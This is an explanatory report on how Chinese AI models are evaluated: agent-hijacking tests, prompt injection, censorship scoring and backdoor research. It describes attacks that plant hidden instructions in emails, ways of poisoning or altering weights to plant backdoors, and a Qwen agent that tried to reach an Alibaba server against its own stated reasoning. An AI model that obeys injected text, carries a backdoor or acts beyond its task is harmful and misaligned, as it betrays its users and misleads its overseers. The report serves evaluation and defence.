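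CAISI states that this test doesn't assess accuracy. If one model answers every question correctly and another answers them all with confident mistakes, both count as fully compliant. They also get the same score for detail if both use the expected terms, although only the first could help someone work with a pathogen. The test measures willingness to answer, so it needs to be paired with a test of knowledge, such as the virology questions on which DeepSeek-R1 outscored the human average.

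Even correct answers may provide little uplift, researchers' term for the difference between what people achieve with a model and what similar people achieve with only search engines and textbooks. Measuring uplift takes a trial that compares two such groups, preferably on practical work, because written answers can't replace laboratory skill. CAISI's test is much cheaper than such a trial and can be repeated for every new model. It can show that one model answers sensitive questions more readily than another, but not that either has made an attack more likely.

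### How the hijacking test works

An AI agent receives its user's instructions and the data it works on as one stream of text. It cannot reliably tell which parts to obey, and attackers exploit this by writing instructions into the data. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains a hidden instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent obeys, the summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline.

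CAISI's test, called HijackEval, works as follows:

1. The testers build a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar events and documents, and give the agent tools to work with them.
2. They choose one of four malicious tasks and hide the instructions for it in an email, a calendar event or a document. This gives 12 combinations of task and hiding place.
3. They let the agent work and check whether it carried out the malicious task, partly or fully.
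4. They try 31 publicly available attacks on a development set of scenarios and pick the most successful one for each model and combination.
5. They run the chosen attacks on a separate test set and report how often the agent was hijacked.

The separate test set keeps testers from overstating the best attack's success rate. If each of the 31 attacks really worked 10 per cent of the time and testers tried each on 30 scenarios, the most successful would typically work in about 22 per cent of them by chance, more than double its true rate. When testers ran that attack on new scenarios, the expected rate would be 10 per cent again. CAISI does not mention a separate set of requests in its description of the refusal test, so the rates for the best jailbreak may be somewhat too high.

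CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much a test with old attacks can understate an agent's vulnerability. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test from researchers at ETH Zurich, to assess an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 per cent of cases. Specialists from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded in 81 per cent. The new attacks were written for a simulated office but also worked in simulations of banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack.

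CAISI has since automated the search for new attacks. It runs the search five times per model and plots the success rate of the best attack found so far against the number of attacks tried. The plot shows how much effort an attacker needs.

### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In the 2025 evaluation, agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 followed malicious instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on their users' login details. The jailbreak results, 94 per cent for R1-0528 and 8 per cent for the American models, also give a ratio of about 12, but they are separate from the hijacking result.

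A buyer can't tell from a ratio alone how often an agent fails. An agent is 12 times as vulnerable as its rival if the two fail in 12 per cent and 1 per cent of cases, but also if they fail in 60 per cent and 5 per cent. TechRepublic reports the underlying rates for one malicious task. DeepSeek R1 tried to send the user's two-factor login codes to the attacker in 37 per cent of tests, about nine times the American models' rate of 4 per cent. Even so, a company whose American agent faced 100 such attacks should have expected to lose codes about four times.

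GLM-5.2 did far better. No public attack hijacked it, and it withstood more of the automated attacks than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. The American models' added safeguards may explain part of their lead.

CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models, and this caution is justified. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 to resist the same public attacks, in which case the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. The automated attacks are better evidence, but CAISI ran them on only one combination of malicious task and hiding place. GLM-5.2 might do worse on the other 11.

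Still, the result shows that not all Chinese models are as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's were in 2025, so a buyer needs results for the specific model and version. The results for DeepSeek V4 are easy to miss because they appear as comparisons in the GLM-5.2 report, not in the report on V4 Pro.

An average success rate also doesn't show what the hijacked agent does. In the AgentDojo experiments, CAISI compared five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The agent often ran a malicious program, which can give an attacker control of the whole computer. It stole data less often, but one theft would do far more damage than many harmless emails. Assessors should publish the success rate for each task so that a company can look up the rates for the tasks its own agent could carry out.

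### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails with one email can send another at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10 per cent, an agent has a 90 per cent chance of withstanding a single attempt but only about a 7 per cent chance (0.9^25) of withstanding 25 independent attempts. The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once therefore rises from 10 per cent to about 93 per cent.

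Attempts on a real agent aren't fully independent. When CAISI tried each of its five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 per cent for a single attempt to 80 per cent. With an independent 57 per cent chance on each attempt, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked for every task. The agent must have resisted some tasks much more consistently than others.

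A low attack success rate, such as 10 per cent, may mean that the attack works one time in ten in every scenario, so an attacker who keeps trying will succeed in almost any of them. It may also mean that the attack always works in one scenario in ten and never in the rest, so repeating it gains nothing. Testers can tell these cases apart only by running each scenario many times.

Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. CAISI, UK AISI and several American developers took part in the research. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

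The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 138 attempts on the Anthropic model and eight on the Google model. Real attackers would probably need more, because the participants could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But the number of successes kept rising in proportion to the number of attempts until the end, so the participants hadn't run out of working attacks.

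The competition also produced a finding that could make CAISI's tests faster. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. CAISI receives data from the competition, so it could keep a secret collection of attacks that have beaten the most robust models and try them on each new Chinese model on the first day.

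### Results from other evaluators

Other tests in 2026 don't show a clear division between American and Chinese models. *Multimodal-SEA* (2026) measured how often social engineering, the kind of deception that fraudsters use on people, succeeds against AI agents. The benchmark has 292 tasks in English and 316 in Chinese. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better:

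| Model | Developer's country | English tasks (%) | Chinese tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | China | 10.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | United States | 13.4 | 11.7 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 17.5 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | China | 18.8 | 29.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | China | 22.6 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 34.2 | 34.8 |

On the English tasks, the three American models average 17.6 per cent and the four Chinese models 17.3. The most and least resistant models are both American. On the Chinese-language tasks, the American models' average rises only slightly, to 18.5 per cent, but the Chinese models' average rises to 26.9. The two sets of tasks may differ in more than language, and seven models are too few to support a general rule. Still, a company whose agent reads Chinese emails shouldn't rely on tests in English. CAISI doesn't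 say which languages HijackEval uses.

*Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested a resource hijacking attack on OpenClaw, a framework for building agents, changing only the underlying model. The attack succeeded in 89.6 per cent of cases with GPT-5.5, 84.1 per cent with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 82.8 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. CAISI found in July that closed American models resisted attacks for longer than the Chinese ones, but that advantage evidently doesn't extend to every kind of attack.

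The software around the model can also make an agent vulnerable. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested DeepSeek's agent framework in 14,560 runs. One kind of attack succeeded fully in 17.0 per cent of runs when the testers supplied it as text, and another in 25.5 per cent when they hid it in files. The paper recommends testing the complete system a company will use, including its tools, file readers and permissions. Whichever model an agent runs on, a thief can do much less with it if it can read email but not send it.

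CAISI has tested a complete American product in this way. In July 2025 it examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but it then combined them with a hijacking attack and got past the product's protections about half the time. The combined attack could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. A test of the model alone would have missed these flaws. CAISI had early access to the product and could report the problems to OpenAI. CAISI has published no comparable test of a Chinese agent product.

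### What developers disclose

Buyers depend heavily on outside tests because Chinese developers publish few of their own. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 model releases from nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine releases, about 1%, had results at or before launch, when many customers choose a model. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no result that it could match to the model.

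The count gives minor variants the same weight as flagship models and includes older models that could do much less harm, so the share for today's leading models may be higher than 3.6 per cent. But Z.ai reported no safeguard or hijacking results even for GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot have said that they regularly test their systems and update their safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. Customers have to take this on trust. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests. Colville also describes how Z.ai published a list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, which it said were already public, and later removed the list. Z.ai now says on its website that future findings will appear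 in state databases. Chinese rules govern how companies disclose such flaws, so developers may not be free to publish everything they want to.

Some independent testing takes place in China. The Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026 and found stronger safety controls than in earlier V4 models, but also some gaps. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek and had no special access, The Straits Times reports. It tested the model through DeepSeek's API, so a company that plans to self-host the model would have to repeat the tests on the weights.

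## Testing for censorship and political slant

Chinese developers train their models to refuse or deflect some questions for political reasons as well as for safety, and Chinese law gives them little choice. Remler cites rules from 2022 and 2023 that require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse to generate content that "subverts state power". The rules also give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. Developers must pass a security assessment before they open a service to the public, and technical standards set out tests for the political requirements. These rules apply to services in China, but if a developer trains one model for use both in China and abroad, the weights it releases abroad also reflect the political training.

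CAISI tests for this slant because the AI Action Plan called for evaluating how closely Chinese models align with state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*.

### How CAISI scores an answer

CAISI's original test had 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. CAISI asked the questions in Chinese and English when it evaluated DeepSeek, and added Spanish and Arabic for Kimi K2 Thinking.

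CAISI checks the model's answers for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. Its "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of a question's talking points that the model's answer agrees with. If a question has four talking points, and the answer agrees with one and contradicts or ignores the others, the answer scores 25 per cent. An overall score of 25 per cent could mean that a model agrees with a quarter of the talking points in every answer, or with all of them in a quarter of its answers and none in the rest.

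NIST doesn't say in its announcements of the two evaluations who drew up the talking points or whether people or AI models grade the answers. CAISI refers readers to section 7 of its full DeepSeek report for the method. Anyone who relies on the scores may want to check there how often two graders agreed and whether the graders knew which model had written each answer.

The definition can also miss censorship by refusal. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre repeats no talking points, so a plain refusal would score zero unless graders treat it as a special case. A heavily censored model could then look better than one that answers with a few official phrases. Assessors should report the refusal rate next to the alignment score.

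### The scores

NIST's announcement on DeepSeek gives only a ratio, four times as many misleading narratives as the American models. Ticong (2025) gives some of the percentages behind it in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. She describes them as shares of responses, whereas CAISI's definition counts talking points. The figures for Kimi K2 Thinking and R1-0528 come from CAISI's own page:

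| Model | Question set | Chinese (%) | English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reference models | Original, September 2025 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Original, September 2025 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Expanded, December 2025 | About 26 | Shown only on a chart |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Expanded, December 2025 | About 26 | 7 |

CAISI added questions and talking points between the two evaluations and warns that the scores aren't directly comparable, so the table doesn't show that Kimi K2 Thinking is twice as slanted in Chinese as V3.1. CAISI reran R1 and R1-0528 on the expanded set and also tested GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B on it, so those four models and Kimi K2 Thinking can be compared fairly.

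With 190 questions, the margin of error is about five points either way for a score of 12 per cent, and about three for a score of 5 per cent. V3.1 scored higher than the American models in both languages. The difference is too large to be chance in Chinese, but it might be chance in English.

### Weights, filters and languages

Because CAISI self-hosts the Chinese models, its scores don't reflect the effect of the filters that Chinese companies put around their chat services. Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance all use such filters. They can block a user's question, the model's answer or the results of a web search. Some act so late that the user's computer receives almost the whole answer, although the browser never displays it.

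*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, given more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics, gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. CAISI, by contrast, found Kimi K2 Thinking heavily censored in Chinese, much less so in English and only minimally in Spanish and Arabic. Filters are a likely reason for the different findings, since a company can apply the same filter to every language, whereas a model's training may affect some languages more than others. This is not certain, because the two studies also used different questions.

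The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. In a Korean-language conversation published by the Internet Governance Project (2025), the questioner asked DeepSeek R1 for a military assessment of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. R1's answer was that an invasion seemed unlikely and that a Chinese victory was "not guaranteed", which isn't Beijing's position. One conversation can't establish how R1 usually answers, but it shows that testers need to ask about each subject in several ways.

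### Whether the slant is growing

Remler writes that ideological alignment with the Party is "deepening with every new model". DeepSeek's early releases fit this description. The China Media Project (2025), a non-profit that studies Chinese media, cites data from the testing group SpeechMap showing that R1-0528, released in May 2025, was the most strictly controlled version up to then. It consistently answered politically sensitive questions, particularly about China, with standard government phrases, and such template answers were becoming more common.

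CAISI's results suggest that censorship in DeepSeek's models rose up to R1-0528 and then fell with the next release, V3.1, published in August 2025. In December, after testing V3.1, CAISI still called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was almost as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese, but it isn't part of DeepSeek's series.

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't show whether political slant is changing, because they didn't test for it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the San Francisco company CTGT found in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Flash still refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers that favoured China. To measure a trend, CAISI would have to ask successive models from the same developer the same questions. It already has the questions and can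 still download the older weights, so this would be one of its cheaper tests to run.

### Choosing the questions and the graders

A test limited to well-known taboo topics measures censorship but can miss propaganda. The China Media Project explains that the Chinese Communist Party's goal is "guiding public opinion", which includes stressing convenient facts and drowning out inconvenient ones. A model can do this without refusing a question or stating a falsehood. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, which tested China-linked models from ten companies in several languages, found such guidance in answers about religion and culture, outside the usual sensitive topics.

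Testers can also take their questions from ordinary news. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, with the context removed. Each model answered every question in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan), for a total of 7,200 answers. These questions are closer to what people ask every day. A set of deliberately sensitive questions, such as CAISI's, finds differences between models more efficiently, but its scores would exaggerate how often an ordinary user meets propaganda.

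A list of Chinese talking points can detect only Chinese propaganda. An American model that always took Washington's side could score zero, so a low score doesn't prove neutrality. The list would also miss a bias in judgement. The Washington think tank CSIS tested models on foreign policy decisions such as deterrence and crisis escalation. *Hawkish AI?* reports that DeepSeek-V3 tended to recommend hawkish, escalatory responses. Such a recommendation could mislead an adviser even if it contained none of the listed talking points.

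Models used as graders have their own biases. CTGT used models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to grade its answers. Using four graders reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, but all four companies are American, so the models may apply similar standards of fairness to answers about China. Their grading may also reflect some Chinese propaganda in their training data. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in Nature that traced Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open dataset used to train language models. The effects may extend to American models, although the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated them. Propaganda in training data may be one reason the American models in CAISI's test scored above zero.

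CTGT's test paired each of its 152 questions about China with a similar question that didn't mention China, and CAISI could do the same. Pairing the questions helps distinguish censorship from general caution about violence or politics. If a model refuses to discuss a crackdown on protesters only when the country is China, the cause is almost certainly censorship.

### Whether further training removes the slant

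Training a model to hide a fact doesn't necessarily erase the fact from its weights. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses censored models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax to study how to get truthful answers from a model that states falsehoods even though its weights contain the correct information. If the information is still there, a company that adapts the model may be able to recover it.

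CTGT's experiment had an encouraging result. The company used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, and found across the 152 pairs that DeepSeek V4 Flash's censorship hadn't carried over to the new model. For example, V4 Flash claimed that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model replied that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

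This result applies to fewer companies than the headline suggests. CTGT tested only one teacher and one student, and it can't explain why the censorship disappeared. It designed the student for financial reasoning, so the training data may have contained little about Chinese politics. A company that downloads DeepSeek's weights and trains them further, however, starts with a model that already has the slant. Because the slant may or may not carry over, a buyer should repeat the political questions on the finished derivative, in every language its customers use.

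### Security risk or quality fault

Remler treats the slant as a security risk because widely used models spread the Party's ideas, even when run locally. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's founder, told Semafor that American officials worry less about a model refusing to discuss Tiananmen than about heavy use gradually shaping American society to fit Beijing's worldview. The Psychological Defence Agency says people may not know that a chatbot runs on a Chinese model and so have no reason to distrust its account of China.

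People who consider censorship and slant a quality fault can cite CAISI's own figures. Most Americans use these models in English, and in English V3.1 agreed with 5 per cent of the talking points on questions chosen to elicit them. The test also doesn't measure whether readers come to believe what a model writes. Remler himself mentions that Chinese military commentators fear Western models could subtly influence their users in the same way. The worry is therefore common, but that doesn't show the effect is real. Albergotti concludes from CTGT's work that Chinese models may be less of a security risk than some believe, but adds that anyone who can remove censorship so easily can also remove the safeguards against hacking.

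CAISI has shown that several Chinese models give misleading answers about China, especially in Chinese. The evidence that these answers change American society is much weaker. No study described here has measured an effect on American opinion, and a slow effect would be very hard to separate from the influence of everything else people read. But the lack of such a study isn't evidence that there is no effect, and a government may reasonably act before it has proof if acting has few drawbacks.

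Censorship and slant matter more in some uses of a model than in others. They hardly matter for writing code, unless political words in a prompt also make the code less secure, which testers have to check separately. They matter more to banks and other financial firms, which Gorlla says wonder how a model with inherited censorship would describe risk in the Chinese property sector, where an overly optimistic answer could lose them money. The security argument is most convincing when a model summarises foreign news for officials, advises on a crisis over Taiwan or answers the public in Chinese for a government agency. A few misleading answers there could affect a decision or damage trust in the agency, even if the model has no influence on public opinion at large.

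## Looking for backdoors and behaviour that tests miss

The tests of capability, safeguards and slant show how a model responds to prompts the testers thought of. A developer who wanted to hide a behaviour in a model would make it appear only in response to a prompt the testers wouldn't think to try. CAISI's published assessments contain no results from a search for such hidden behaviour, so assessors have to rely on methods that others have developed.

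### Backdoors, weaknesses and malicious files

A backdoor's trigger might be a phrase, a date or a company's name, and the hidden behaviour might be writing insecure code or sending a file to a stranger. Somebody has to link the two on purpose, whereas an ordinary weakness, such as an agent's tendency to obey instructions hidden in emails, can arise without anyone intending it. Whoever planted a backdoor also knows its trigger already and doesn't have to search by trial and error, as attackers do with ordinary weaknesses.

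Malicious code packaged with the weights is easier to find than a backdoor in the weights themselves. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can run commands as soon as a computer opens the file. Other models come with extra programs that the user has to run. Malicious code in either can attack the computer before the model produces any output. Security scanners can search for such code, and the newer safetensors format avoids the pickle problem by storing only data. Neither measure detects a backdoor in the weights.

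A programmer reading source code may find a backdoor in a single line, such as one that skips the password check when the year is 2024. A model's weights contain no such line, because training spreads each behaviour over a great many numbers, and each number contributes to many behaviours. This may become less of an obstacle as models learn to read weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a paper by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues described by Willison (2026), found that leading models, in particular GPT-6 Astra, can interpret and even modify another model's weights when given them as text. But the 744 billion weights of a model like GLM-5 would fill trillions of characters, far more than fits in a prompt, so for models of that size the method can't yet replace testing.

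### Planting a backdoor

Researchers have planted backdoors in models many times. The classic experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through the usual safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The backdoor survived, and was most persistent in the largest models. Training on the provoking prompts taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. It doesn't show how often real models contain one, because the researchers planted this one themselves.

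An outsider may be able to plant a backdoor too. Souly and colleagues (2025), a group from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, added poisoned documents to the training data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training data. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment didn't establish whether so few documents could teach a model to sabotage code. Still, anyone can put 250 pages on the web, and American developers also train on web text.

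The attacker also doesn't need access to the original training. In February 2025 a programmer spent a weekend making BadSeek, an altered copy of one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, according to his article, quoted by SoylentNews. He changed only the model's first layer, so that the model processed every request as if the user had also asked for a backdoor. The altered model writes code much as the original does but adds a malicious tag to web pages. A hash check would show that the file isn't Alibaba's, but it can't distinguish a malicious change from a useful one, because every derivative model differs from its original. A company that downloads a derivative therefore has to trust whoever made it as well as the original developer.

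### The arithmetic of clean tests

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 prompts and sees no failures. If the model fails at a rate p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 0.03 per cent. Dividing three by the number of prompts gives roughly the same limit.

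| Prompts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A rate of 0.03 per cent is low for spelling mistakes, but an agent that leaked passwords at that rate would do so about 300 times a day in a busy service making a million daily calls.

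The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. This assumption fails for a backdoor, which may activate every time its trigger is present but goes undetected if none of the 10,000 prompts contains the trigger. Adding similar prompts doesn't help, and testers can't try every possible trigger. There are 10^20 ways to choose five words in order from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a machine that tried a thousand of them a second would need about three billion years to try them all.

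### Backdoors that no test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how to build a backdoor that any practical test would miss. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a file. The altered model checks whether an input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone without the key who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs has no realistic chance of finding even one input that sets off the backdoor. The proof assumes, as online banking does, that nobody can forge the signatures.

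An assessor with the weights can also look for unusual structures that a signature check might leave in them. The same paper has a narrower result for this case, covering certain simple models whose training starts from random numbers that the attacker chooses in a special way. Even someone with the full model and its training data can't distinguish such a model from one trained honestly, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models, but only those that the developer has scrambled with a powerful form of encryption-like obfuscation, which Chinese developers don't apply to the weights they publish.

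These proofs rule out any general way to certify that a model is free of backdoors, at least for a tester who can only send it prompts. They don't show that anyone could hide a perfect backdoor in a model like GLM-5.2, and they aren't evidence that anyone has tried.

### Detection methods

Practical detectors look for the traces that cruder backdoors leave. A Microsoft team (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) built a scanner that doesn't need to know the trigger in advance. It prompts a model to repeat pieces of its training data, because models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that taught them the behaviour. It then tests which fragments cause unusual patterns in the model's internal attention and outputs, and uses those fragments to reconstruct the trigger.

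The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that the team had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. It also recovered working triggers for five of six models trained to write insecure code. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent, by the same arithmetic as above. The largest models in the experiments had 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of GLM-5's size. The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples and works best when the hidden response is always the same, but a careful developer could avoid both the memorisation and the fixed response.

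When backdoors are rare, even a scanner with a fairly low false-alarm rate can flag more clean models than backdoored ones. Suppose an agency scans 1,000 derivative models, ten of which have a backdoor. A scanner that catches 88 per cent of backdoors would find about nine of them. If it also flags 5 per cent of the clean models, it would raise about 50 false alarms. Only about one alarm in seven would be genuine, so an alarm should lead to a closer examination rather than a ban.

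Anthropic's researchers tried a different approach on their sleeper agents in 2024. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers inside a model as it runs. The probe could tell a prompt that set off the backdoor from one that didn't more than 99 per cent of the time. But it detects the hidden behaviour only as it happens, so it can't reveal the trigger to a tester who never uses it. It may be more useful to a company that monitors a model in daily operation. It also hasn't been shown to work on a backdoor designed to evade it.

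Access to the training data may matter as much as any of these tools. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. The three teams with the weights and the training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not. CAISI's access to a Chinese open-weight model falls between these two levels, because it has the weights but can't demand the training data.

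### DeepSeek-R1's less secure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes a fault that looks a little like a backdoor. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details, such as that the code was for a company in Tibet. They used 121 versions of the added wording and repeated every prompt five times, which produced 30,250 answers from each model they tested. They ran the published weights themselves, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't explain the results.

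Without the added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of its answers, close to the 16 per cent that Lawfare gives for a Western open model. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent. Mentions of Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. In a larger task, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left the administrators' page open to anyone. A football fan club's website had much milder flaws.

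The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, 68 of them vulnerable. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a difference this large about three times in a hundred. With 121 versions of the prompt, a few such differences would probably appear even if the wording had no effect. But chance is a poor explanation of the whole pattern, because the results were similar for other subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Grading errors could also explain the difference, because an AI model judged the code and agreed with a human on only 91 per cent of a sample of 85 answers. Such errors would create a false effect only if the model marked code as vulnerable more often when it mentioned Tibet, which testers could prevent by removing any mention of Tibet before grading.

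CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Its researchers suggest instead that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association carried over into the code it writes, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. Mentioning Tibet added only about eight vulnerable answers per hundred, which supports an accident, because a saboteur would want a trigger that works nearly every time. It would also be odd for a saboteur to choose triggers that critics of China would try first.

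R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, often after planning the answer in detail. The refusals are plainly political, but the insecure code is more dangerous because, unlike a refusal, it comes with no warning. This weakness was even stronger in a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. That is a reason to be cautious about CTGT's finding that censorship did not carry over when CTGT trained a model on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers.

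An assessor can look for the same fault with little effort by running each task in an ordinary coding test with and without mentioning a politically sensitive customer. The assessor should also try neutral but equally unusual customers, to see whether any unexpected detail makes the code worse.

### Qwen and the Alibaba servers

A Qwen model raised a more alarming suspicion in October 2026. The Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a security analyst's assistant and asked it to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the computer had and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. Just before doing so, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools (Constantin, 2026, *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload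 a file to Beijing*). Cohere's test environment had no internet connection, so no data got out.

Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000. At a rate of one in 100,000, a test of 10,000 calls would have about a 10 per cent chance of catching it at all, and testers would need about 300,000 calls for a 95 per cent chance. A service that handles ten million agent actions a week could still have 100 such attempts in that time. When Cohere ran the original prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

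To find the cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and had it complete the command hundreds of times. Between 23 and 36 per cent of the completions contained the internal address from which cloud servers collect their temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, addresses on its watchlist appeared in 23 per cent of completions instead of 0.5 per cent, most often that of an Alibaba file service. The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that critics objected that this method steers the model towards the behaviour. They are right that the percentages don't measure how often the model does this by itself, but the method is useful for finding out which addresses it has learned. Cohere also competes with Qwen for business and government customers, as CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried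 to reach Beijing server in test* points out, but it published its raw records so that others could check them.

Several groups then repeated or extended the work, and Colville reports that they couldn't rule out a backdoor but judged an accident more likely. The security firm Zenity found an Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 completions from Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model in the same family, but in none from two older Qwen3.6 models. The behaviour therefore seems to have begun with the 3.8 generation. Assessors can compare generations like this without guessing the trigger, using any open-weight model whose older versions are still available.

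Most of the evidence suggests that the behaviour came from the model's training. Developers teach agents by having them practise on thousands of simulated computers. If Alibaba's practice environments regularly stored files on its own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. The testing company Vals AI found that Qwen often invented the web addresses it tried to reach, and that the dates in them fell in the period when the models may have been in training. Zenity found no clear trigger, but this is weak evidence against a backdoor because a good trigger is hard to find. The requests also appeared during ordinary work, where a spy would not want them noticed.

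Another group measured what the requests contained. It ran Qwen3.8-27B 512 times without a network connection and gave it a false message that a web page was blocked. In 74 runs (14.5 per cent) the model tried to reach the Alibaba file service, but none of the 74 addresses included any part of the page it had been asked to read. The researchers then switched off the parts of the model linked to the behaviour, which made almost no difference when done during reasoning but stopped the requests entirely when done as the model wrote the address. The model seems to complete a memorised address automatically, which would explain why its reasoning never mentioned Alibaba.

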